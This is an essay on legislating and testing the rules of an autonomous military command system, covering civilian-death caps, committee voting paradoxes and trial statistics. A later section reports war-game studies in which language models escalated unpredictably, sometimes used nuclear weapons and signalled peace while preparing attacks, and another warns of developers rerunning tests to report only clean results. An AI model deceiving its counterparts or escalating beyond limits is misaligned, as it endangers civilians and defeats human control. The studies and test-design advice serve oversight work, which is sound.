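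The argument is sound, but it is a reason to plan for gaps, not to leave the rules unwritten. Economists who study contracts ask who should decide when a contract does not cover a case. The draft remit's clause on doubtful cases gives that decision to an officer. The number of officers needed depends on how often such cases arise. If a tenth of the 500 decisions in a ten-minute missile attack fell into gaps, 50 cases at two minutes each would need ten officers working at once. The legislature could reduce that number by choosing separate defaults, such as "fire" for interceptions over open country and "hold" for strikes on the ground.

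Parties to a contract often leave matters open because they expect to know more later. The six-month limit in the draft remit similarly lets the legislature add a rule about moving hospitals once it has seen the problem. A short remit is therefore useful even to members who fully trust the executive.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a lesson from research on pay. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less of the teaching that nobody measures. Similarly, a command system that is highly rewarded for each launcher it destroys could neglect harms that its sensors measure badly, such as a power cut that stops a hospital's ventilators. Designers may need to set a weaker reward for destroying launchers, even though launchers are easy to count.

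### Proportionality without a measure

Proportionality is particularly hard to write as a rule for a machine because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, and neither has an agreed unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for an international prosecutor concluded in 2000 that a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would probably value the two differently. It suggested relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". Devitt describes proportionality as an individual assessment that commanders have a legal duty to make, although case law has tried to develop this more objective standard.

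If the law requires a person's judgement, no coded formula can fully comply with it. Drafters can partly address this by setting a limit on expected civilian deaths low enough that most strikes within it are likely to be proportionate. The legislature can also debate a numerical limit openly. But the limit cannot replace the legal test, because a strike likely to kill one civilian to destroy an empty truck would meet almost any limit and would probably still be unlawful.

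Armed forces already use such numbers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They reportedly proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all, so the threshold does not seem to have prevented any of them.

### A cap on civilian deaths

Suppose the legislature adds a stricter rule to the regional defence system's specification, forbidding any strike with more than five expected civilian deaths. If the system makes 40 strikes on launchers in one day, with four expected civilian deaths each, every strike complies, but the expected total is 160 deaths. The draft remit's ceiling on explosives would allow 200 full-sized strikes a day, so the rule would permit up to 1,000 expected civilian deaths a day.

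A per-strike cap on deaths, like one on explosives, also needs a daily total. A human headquarters might notice by the tenth strike that something had gone wrong, but a per-strike cap alone would not make the system stop. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that laws written for people may be inadequate for machines that act at superhuman speed or scale. *Mechanical Conscience* similarly criticises ethical governors for judging single actions or short plans. It proposes a running measure of accumulated deviation, called "mechanical guilt", that auditors can check in real time. A simple counter would be enough for a cap on deaths.

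The repaired rule could read as follows:

> The system may not make a strike with more than five expected civilian deaths, or one that would raise the expected total for the previous 24 hours above 20. Strikes within 200 metres and one hour of each other count as one strike. An officer must decide on any strike above these limits.

The 24-hour period has no fixed starting point, so the system cannot use up one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. The sentence on nearby strikes prevents the system from splitting an attack with eight expected deaths into two attacks with four each.

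With the repair, the system can make only five strikes on its own, at four expected deaths each, and the other 35 go to officers. Checking them would take 70 minutes of officers' time, which is manageable over a whole day. The delay matters more, because launchers move. If all 35 launchers escaped and each then killed one person in the region, the rule would have spared 140 civilians across the border, but 35 people at home would have died. If each launcher killed four people, the numbers would be equal. A legislature that valued all civilians equally would accept the first outcome, but its members would have to defend it to the families of the 35 people killed.

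Officers might instead approve nearly everything, as in 2003, and the total would rise back towards 160. The legislature could prevent this by setting a second ceiling, perhaps 60 expected deaths a day, that even officers could not exceed when using this system.

An enemy who learned the limit on total deaths could also exploit it by parking old launchers beside blocks of flats, waiting for the system to use up its allowance, and then bringing out its better ones. This is a reason to keep the exact number in the classified annex, although an observant enemy might work it out anyway. The limit also depends on accurate estimates. If the software predicts four deaths whenever the true average is eight, a limit of 20 predicted deaths permits an average of 40 actual deaths.

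Finally, the system has to ration its allowance. Suppose it makes five strikes in the morning, each with four expected deaths, and each prevents one death at home. In the evening it finds a launcher for much heavier missiles. Destroying it would probably also kill four civilians but would prevent 30 deaths at home. The system has used up its allowance, so it must wait for an officer, and the launcher may escape. If the rule had reserved eight expected deaths for the most dangerous launchers, the system could have made three strikes in the morning and one in the evening. It would have prevented 33 deaths instead of five, with 16 expected deaths across the border instead of 20. But to write that reserve into the rule, the legislature must decide how many deaths at home a strike has to prevent to justify four across the border, and its members are unlikely to agree.

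## Settling moral disagreement inside the oversight body

Members who disagree about how many deaths at home a strike must prevent to justify killing four people across the border can put the question to a vote. But a moral specification contains many connected questions, and majority votes on them can contradict each other even if every member's views are consistent. When they do, the voting procedure can determine which strikes the system makes.

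### How consistent members produce inconsistent rules

Suppose the nine-member oversight body drafts the regional defence system's specification and the legislature then votes on it. The draft remit forbids attacks on power stations, but the military wants permission to attack one across the border that supplies both enemy launch sites and a town. The members agree that the system may strike the station only if it is a military objective and the civilian harm would be acceptable. They split into three blocs of three.

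| Bloc | Military objective? | Civilian harm acceptable? | May the system strike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Vote | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

Suppose an oversight committee has three blocs, none with a majority, and must decide whether the system may strike a town's power supply. The strike is allowed only if it would bring a military advantage and would not harm too many civilians. Bloc A thinks the strike meets both conditions. Bloc B thinks it would bring an advantage, but that the power cut would kill too many patients in the town's hospital. Bloc C thinks the hospital and the launch sites all have generators, so a power cut would do little harm but bring no military advantage. If the chair puts each condition to a vote, both pass and the system may strike. If the chair asks directly whether the system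 may strike, Blocs B and C vote no and it may not.

A majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant broke its terms, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts.

A more sophisticated voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit consider procedures that work for any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally and treat every question alike. They prove that no such procedure can guarantee that a body will answer every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its answers. The proof covers both simple and special majorities. The oversight body therefore has to give up at least one of these properties.

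A body that writes rules for a machine will tend to vote on conditions, because software needs them to handle cases that nobody has listed. Its members may then never vote on the strikes themselves. Suppose a nine-member body sets three conditions for a strike that cuts the power, including that no safer way of cutting it exists. If three equal blocs each reject a different condition, every condition still passes by 6 to 3. The system is then allowed to strike, although all nine members think it should not.

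### A cycle over priorities

Votes on priorities can go wrong in another way. Suppose the specification needs a top priority for cases where completing the mission, protecting civilians and protecting the state's own troops conflict, and the blocs rank these aims as follows.

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Mission | Civilians | Troops |
| B | Civilians | Troops | Mission |
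| C | Troops | Mission | Civilians |

Suppose an oversight committee has three blocs of three members, who disagree about whether to give priority to the mission, civilians or troops. Blocs A and C rank the mission above civilians, A and B rank civilians above troops, and B and C rank troops above the mission. Each preference wins by 6 to 3, so the majority's ranking is circular. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

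Committees usually choose among three options by voting on two and then putting the winner against the third. If the chair starts with the mission against civilians, the mission wins and then loses to troops. If the first vote is civilians against troops, the final winner is the mission, and if it is troops against the mission, the final winner is civilians. The chair can therefore choose the top priority by holding it back until the last vote.

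Members who foresee the result can vote tactically. In the first sequence, bloc A would end up with troops, its last choice. If it votes for civilians in the first round, civilians beat the mission and then troops, and bloc A gets its second choice. The body would then have put civilians first partly because bloc A's three members, who ranked the mission higher, correctly predicted how the others would vote.

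Voting cycles are not very common. If nine members ranked three options at random, a cycle would arise about 8 per cent of the time, and real views are less varied than random ones. But a specification may contain dozens of such choices, and the members would not notice a cycle unless somebody put all three pairs to a vote.

### Voting on conditions, cases or numbers

Voting on conditions gives the software rules that it can apply to new cases, and lets outsiders see the reasons behind them. Voting on cases keeps the results closer to what members want, but it leaves the engineers to work out what the decisions have in common. If the body allows a strike on one power station and forbids a strike on another, the engineers may not know whether the hospital or the generators made the difference.

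A sensible compromise is for members to vote first on the conditions for a strike and then on a few dozen test cases. If the conditions permit a strike that a majority rejects, the system is barred from carrying it out until members revise a condition or change their minds about the case. This procedure favours restraint over treating every question alike, since a vote against a strike can override a vote for the conditions that permit it.

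Discussion before the vote can also help. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma disappears if the members can be seated in a row so that, on every question, all those who agree sit on one side of all those who disagree. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers then match those of the member in the middle, so they are consistent because that member's views are. If engineers convinced bloc C that the launch sites had no generators, the first condition would pass by 9 to 0, and the second condition and the strike would each pass by 6 to 3.

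The oversight body can vote more easily on a single number than on a general principle. Members who disagree about how certain the system must be before it fires at a lorry can be ordered from the lowest threshold to the highest, and the median member's number beats any other in a head-to-head vote. But when members vote on several numbers as a package, such as a daily cap on civilian deaths together with a reserve for the most dangerous launchers, every package can lose to some other package.

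### Requiring more votes to permit force

Requiring a larger majority can prevent contradictions, but it leaves some questions undecided. List and Pettit report that votes on *k* linked questions never contradict each other if each answer needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. The power station case has three questions, the two conditions and the strike itself, so each answer needs more than two thirds of the votes, or at least seven out of nine. If seven members accept the first condition and seven accept the second, at least five accept both, so at most four can vote against the strike, too few to reject it. The same threshold rules out the cycle over priorities, because each preference had only six votes.

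The number of votes needed rises with the number of linked questions. Five questions would require eight of the nine members to agree, and nine questions would require all nine members. In the power station example, no answer gets seven votes, so the body decides nothing. List and Pettit warn that most groups run this way would be in "a state of suspended animation".

Undecided questions are less of a problem for an autonomous command system than for most organisations, because the legislature can set a default. The system may not carry out a kind of strike unless at least seven members vote to permit it, and until they do, the decision stays with human officers. Forbidding a kind of strike could take only five votes. These thresholds reflect a reasonable view that wrongly letting a machine kill is worse than wrongly sending a decision to an officer.

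Requiring seven of nine votes to authorise force suits strikes on the ground better than defence against incoming missiles. Suppose six members want to let interceptors fire over a town even though debris may fall on it, and three object. The three would prevail, and the missiles might land on the town. A simple majority is better for interceptions because failing to act can also kill people.

Members could also try to avoid the higher threshold by presenting a permission as a clarification of a ban, for instance by voting that a rule against strikes near homes does not apply to launchers. The procedure should therefore require seven votes for any change that lets the system strike something it previously could not, whatever the wording.

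### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, which is how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and called this "a kind of metaphor". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea in more detail. An oversight body could adapt it by agreeing how much weight each theory deserves and working out what the imagined delegates would accept.

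In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that the decision will be made by a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose 60 delegates care most about protecting the home region and 40 care most about sparing civilians across the border. The first group wants to fire at every launcher near homes, and the second wants to fire at none of them. A third option is to fire only after a drone has taken a closer look. Each group gives its favourite option 100 points on its own scale, the other group's favourite 0 and the drone option 80.

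Without a deal, the first group expects 60 points from the lottery and the second expects 40, so both do better by agreeing on the drone. Under ordinary majority voting, the first group would win and get its 100 points, so it would have no reason to bargain. The lottery protects minorities, but it does not let a moral theory dominate because its supporters claim that the stakes are enormous, since a delegate who regards every civilian death as infinitely bad still has one vote.

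In this version, members believe a lottery will decide the vote, but the option with the most votes wins, because a real lottery might select something that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception. A real lottery over the rules for killing people would be hard to defend after the first bad strike. Staff could simulate the bargaining instead, but the result would depend on the points they assigned to each option. If the second group valued the drone option at 30 points, for example, it would prefer the 40 it expected from the lottery and there would be no deal.

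Members can also manipulate the weights. A member who honestly divides her confidence among three theories has less influence on each weight than a colleague who claims to be certain. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the approach does not eliminate cycles either. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Taking all decisions together avoids this but is usually far too complicated.

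A short specification may be simple enough for members to settle as one package. Members who care most about foreign civilians could accept looser rules for interceptions over open country in return for strict ones near homes. Legislators make such trades all the time, and they don't need to agree on how likely any moral theory is to be true.

### Learning the rules from recorded judgements

Instead of voting on rules, the body could have software learn them from many people's decisions about particular cases. Researchers call this virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a version for self-driving cars in four steps:

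1. They collected choices between pairs of accidents, such as one that kills three passengers and one that kills a pedestrian. The data came from Moral Machine, a public website, and included 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people.
2. They used each person's choices to train a model of that person's preferences.
3. They combined these models into a single model of everyone's preferences.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, the combined model predicts how people would rank the available options, and a voting rule picks one.

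They also proved that most common voting rules would pick the same option under standard models of preference, which removes one source of dispute. The fourth step applies only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. A command system would need the same restriction, so that a popular preference could not override the law of armed conflict.

The approach would let members judge realistic cases without having to agree on principles. But combining the models can hide disagreement. If the three blocs' rankings of mission, civilians and troops were averaged, the three priorities would tie, and a few careless answers could decide which came first. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also reports that the *Moral Machine* data has only 13 comparisons per respondent, so the individual models have low accuracy.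 An oversight body could ask nine members for hundreds of answers each, but the models would then reflect only those nine people's views.

Members' moral views may not be stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered some of the questions again in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. The studies were small, with 30 and 82 participants, and none of the questions concerned war. Still, if nine members each had an independent 15 per cent chance of departing from their usual answer, a vote that would normally go 5 to 4 would go the other way about 35 per cent of the time. The body should therefore vote on close questions more than once, on different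 days.

Such data are also easy to misread. In a related project on kidney exchange, researchers used people's choices to set weights for different types of patient. Noothigattu and colleagues object that preferring a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time does not make saving the young one nine times as valuable. The same mistake would distort the weight a command system gives to a lorry driver's life. Recorded judgements are probably most useful as test cases for rules the members have written themselves.

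### Vague wording

Members who cannot agree on a rule can often agree on wording that each side can read its own way. Both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that The Contrarian's *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules* calls ambiguous. Senators can vote for it whether they want an officer to approve every human target or want people to set only broad limits.

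Legislatures often write vague laws for good reasons. Members can agree that civilians deserve protection without agreeing why, and courts can work out the details as cases arise. But American courts very rarely review targeting, and somebody has to turn the law's wording into data, labels and numbers before the software can work.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in AI development at which such choices arise, including which data to collect, how to label it, what to reward in training and how to measure success. A few developers usually make these choices. For the command system, one engineer might have to decide whether to label a photograph of an armed farmer "fighter" or "civilian". Another might choose to penalise a missed launcher twice as heavily as a mistaken strike. Both choices affect who dies, although neither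 looks like a moral rule in the project's documents.

The statute could require the engineers to record every choice about the use of force that the specification left to them, along with the option they took and the main alternative. The oversight body would then vote on the most important choices. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that organisations with technical expertise could represent the public in such decisions. Members would probably dislike the procedure because it would bring back the disagreements the vague phrase had let them avoid.

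### Secret rules

A classified annex can hide a cap on civilian deaths from an enemy who would exploit it, but also from voters. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. A cap that would fail if published because the enemy would park launchers beside flats is easier to defend than one that would fail because citizens would be appalled, but voters cannot tell which reason applies while the cap is secret.

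American surveillance law shows how a public text can mislead people about a secret rule. A statute let the government obtain records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret court accepted that this covered the telephone records of nearly all Americans. A leak revealed this in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the collection. A published ban on "excessive" civilian harm could similarly mislead people if the secret annex set the limit at 50 deaths a strike.

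The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *America, and probably the world, stands on a precipice* that Congress should deliberate on these questions and the American people should have a say. The public could have a say without seeing every parameter. In 2013 the Obama administration published a standard of "near certainty" that drone strikes outside active war zones would not kill civilians, but kept operational details secret. A legislature could similarly publish the order of priorities, the kinds of harm that count and a rough range for each limit. It could release the exact limits after the system stopped using them, when they would be of little use to an enemy but voters could still hold members responsible for them.

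### People with no vote on the rules

The people with the most to lose from the power station decision live in the town across the border and cannot vote for any member of the oversight body. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, wherever they live. Opinion research seldom reaches such people. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, but did not include Ukraine or any other active conflict zone.

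The interests of a state's own soldiers can easily dominate domestic debate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American survey experiment in which 61 per cent supported autonomous weapons when they were presented as more effective and as protection for US soldiers, compared with 41 per cent when they were presented as offensive weapons that were no more effective. But in a Japanese study described in the same review, participants put more emphasis on protecting civilians than on protecting soldiers.

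A legislature may give its own citizens some priority, but the law of armed conflict protects foreign civilians whatever the voters think. Beyond that minimum, members could test each rule by reversing the sides. If they would not accept an enemy system launching a strike expected to kill four people in one of their border towns to prevent 30 deaths on the enemy's side, they should have to explain why their own system may do the same. The body could also give one member the job of arguing for people across the border. That member could not claim to represent them but could at least raise their interests.

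Future legislators will not have voted on the original rules. They can repeal an ordinary statute, but if the American president vetoes the repeal, withdrawing even a narrowly passed permission takes two thirds of both chambers. Earlier votes also limit later ones because the legislature is expected to be consistent. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and is then under pressure in September to cut all other spending. A new majority that wants stricter rules near homes might likewise have to revise the caps, the priorities and the training data.

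Binding future majorities to some extent is useful because rules that members write in peacetime can restrain an angry majority in a war. Strict rules should therefore be hard to loosen, and permissions should be easy to remove. The oversight body could require seven votes to loosen a rule on ground strikes but only five to tighten it, and the legislature could give every permission an end date.

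### Whether legislators should make these choices

Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, asks whether the executive, private companies or Congress should set the guardrails for military AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth's objection to limits set by vendors is a good argument against letting a company choose the moral weights, but it does not settle which part of the government should choose them.

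Legislators have a good claim to settle these disagreements because the choices are about whose deaths to risk, which technical knowledge alone cannot decide. Officers know more about launchers, but they are also responsible for their own troops and their mission, which are two of the three interests in conflict. A legislature includes people who disagree, and it can record their reasons and votes. It can also make a rule harder to drop than a Pentagon policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement over the use of force. The published directive still contained the requirement, so the memo may not have removed it.

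There is a serious case for letting a general set the rules instead of legislators. Officers study the law of armed conflict for years and can be prosecuted for breaking it, while legislators do not face prison for choosing a cap badly. One general's rules are also more likely to be consistent. List and Pettit note that a group can escape the dilemma by giving one person authority, because that person's views need not be combined with anyone else's. In *Штучний інтелект не потребує нових законів* ("AI does not need new laws"), former Army Ranger Will Thibeau argues that existing American law is sufficient as long as responsibility stays with the people who build, approve and use these systems.

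Legislators who follow public opinion may not be especially strict. Jungherr and colleagues found that an AI system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses rated in every country studied, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

Existing law leaves too many of these choices open for Thibeau's argument to succeed. It does not set a weight for the lorry driver's life or rank the mission against the troops, so somebody has to. A single general's rules have the advantage of consistency, but they can still be wrong, and staff can find most contradictions in a committee's rules by running them on test cases. Officers should advise members on how many deaths and missed targets to expect under each rule, and members should then vote on the numbers by name. If members refuse and pass a vague phrase instead,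 officers and engineers will make the choices anyway, and it would be more honest to give them that job openly in the statute.

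## Testing the system before authorising it

The rules for a strike protect people only if the regional defence system follows them, so members need evidence of how it behaves before they vote to authorise it. They should have the results of tests against a realistic enemy, a legal review, a list of known failures, and a named official's certificate vouching for all of these.

### What members should have before they vote

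The tests should include a "red team" that plays the enemy, reads the draft remit and looks for ways to exploit it. The team might jam the radio links, feed the sensors false data, or send five identical lorries out of a tunnel to see which one the system fires at. The officers who supervise the system need testing too. Testers can slip wrong targets into the list awaiting approval and count how many the officers reject.

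Known failures deserve a separate list because organisations often know about a fault long before it kills anyone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this weakness. Members who had read about the fault beforehand could have asked why the batteries relied on the equipment.

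In the United States, the obvious person to sign the certificate is the director of operational test and evaluation. The director is a Senate-confirmed civilian who heads the Pentagon's independent test office. Existing law generally bars a major weapon from full production until the director has reported to the secretary of defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat. Software has no production run in that sense, so a statute should require the certificate before anyone switches the system on. If the president dismissed a director for refusing to sign, senators could ask the next nominee about it.

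### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the Pentagon has reviewed the legality of its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results, and only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure.

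For an ordinary weapon, lawyers ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can answer these questions about an artillery shell by examining it. A command system may fire only lawful shells and still break the law by choosing the wrong targets, so the lawyers reviewing it also need test data, such as how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher at night or in rain. Their approval should state the conditions it depends on. If they approve the system only for daylight, the remit should include that limit.

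The American bills may not cover headquarters software that only gives orders, since a lawyer can argue that such software is not a weapon. The treaty's phrase "method of warfare" could also help here, because it is much harder to argue that the phrase excludes letting a machine choose targets. A legislature could use the same phrase in its own statute.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small rates, this probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so statisticians usually take 3/*n* as the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

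| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate, with 2,000 decisions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 5 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 50 days |

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 36 failures over the six months of the draft remit. The true rate may be well below this upper bound, but the trials alone would not establish that.

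A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Developers will be tempted to restart the test instead. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 decisions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If its developers can run the whole test 14 times and submit only the best result, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. Members should therefore see every run, including abandoned ones.

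They should also ask for separate figures for each kind of decision. If the system makes 40 ground strikes among its 2,000 daily decisions, and the tests use the same mix, only 600 of the 30,000 trials involve a ground strike. Even if all 600 succeed, they show only that fewer than 1 ground strike in 200 goes wrong. Testers should make ground strikes a much larger share of the trials than they are of the system's normal decisions, because these are the most likely to kill civilians.

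Defenders of the system can reasonably object that nobody demands 30,000 clean trials of a human staff. If officers facing the same scenarios make a serious error once in 100 decisions, 300 clean trials are enough to suggest that the system does better. Members should ask for the officers' error rate as well as the system's, but the two rates are not the only consideration. Officers tend to make different mistakes, whereas one software flaw can cause the same error in every battery in the region before anyone notices.

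### What simulated trials leave out

Nobody can run 30,000 live trials of a missile defence. The United States has tried to intercept a target with its main defence against long-range missiles only about twenty times since 1999, and a little over half of the attempts succeeded. Nearly all trials of a command system will therefore take place in simulation, where the 3/*n* rule can be badly misleading.

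The rule assumes that trials are independent, but simulated trials share the same model of the radar, the same map and the same assumptions about the enemy. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small changes. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the outcomes of runs of the same scenario. The 30,000 runs give about as much information as 30,000 / (1 + 99*ρ*) independent trials, or 594 if *ρ* is 0.5. A clean result would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200, which allows up to ten failures a day instead of one every five days. Testers also have to guess *ρ*, because a clean result gives them no failures from which to estimate it.

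In war, several failures can happen at once because they share a cause. If the software mistakes a new model of refrigerated lorry for a launcher, it may go a month without an error and then make a dozen in one afternoon when a convoy of them arrives.

The rule also assumes that the tests draw on the same range of situations as the war. An enemy will try to make that assumption false by studying what the system attacks and changing its own behaviour. A simulation can include only the tricks its designers have thought of, so running it another million times does not test the system against any others.

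Several measures would improve the evidence but not fix it completely. A separate team could write scenarios that the developers never see, and use each one only once. The system could also run in "shadow mode", receiving live data and recording what it would have done while officers make the actual decisions. In a war with 2,000 decisions a day, this would produce 30,000 realistic cases in 15 days, although it would not show how the enemy would have responded to the system's choices. In peacetime, the system would have hardly any missiles to practise on. The most cautious course is to authorise only interceptors over open country at first and add ground strikes in a later vote, once there are records from real use.

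### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle escalation by having them play national leaders in fictional crises. These experiments are most relevant to command systems that use one to plan or sequence operations.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations where copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

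That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' broad choices often resembled the experts', but the models were more aggressive overall and sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A moral specification that only describes an attitude, such as "value restraint", may therefore have little effect, although the models tested are now old.

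Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more demanding experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one without telling the opponent.

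No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models also tried to deceive by signalling peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive moves.

Deadlines strongly affected how the models played. Payne's win rates imply that, in games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. Testers who had run only open-ended games would have missed these changes. Authority under the draft remit ends on 30 June, so some test scenarios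 should be set in the last days of June.

These results come from few games. There were no withdrawals in 21 games, but the true withdrawal rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, even if the games were independent. The set-up also encouraged aggression to some extent. Every game had a winner, and one of the two countries had a leadership described as tolerant of risk, so a model playing that part well would take risks.

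The three experiments mainly measured what models choose when every option is open, so they are weak evidence about whether models obey limits on escalation. A model that launched a nuclear weapon in one of these games was not breaking an order. The results do suggest that designers should not rely on a model's own restraint, and that a model's stated plan is poor evidence of what it will do next. These findings are a good reason to put an ethical governor or an officer between the model and the weapons.

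An oversight body could commission a more direct test. Testers would give the model a written limit, such as a ban on striking near nuclear sites without an officer's approval, and run war games in which breaking the limit is the easiest way to win. They would vary the deadlines and wording between games and count the breaches. If 300 independent games produced no breach, the 3/*n* rule would put the breach rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

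Even that would not establish how a fielded system behaves. The regional defence system would choose among launchers instead of deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and it might use a customised model with different training. A model may also respond differently to a scenario that reads like a game than to messages from a real headquarters. The final tests must therefore use the complete system, with the same model, governor, sensors and officers that will operate in the region.

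### Who tests military AI in the United States

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the programme as the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. Its six tenets cover governance, operators' trust, the product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation and the workforce, and its implementation plan has 64 lines of effort. A deputy secretary set out the tenets in a 2021 memo. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction.

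GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

- Six respondents had identified operational risks in their project, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
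- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- All ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet.

The four projects with no identified risks may be more worrying than the other six, because almost any military AI has operational risks and a team that found none may not have looked hard. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. GAO also cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department.

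The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were occupied in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October.

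Outside testers may also lack access to what they are testing. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the review, reports that an Air Force respondent complained about suppliers' proprietary models that lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The oversight body should make testers' access a condition of the contract, since a supplier has little reason to grant it after the sale.

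The independent test office has shrunk as well. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The office had only 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), which explains why some reports describe a cut of about half and others about three quarters. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The administration has also proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's Arabic summary of a Responsible Statecraft article.

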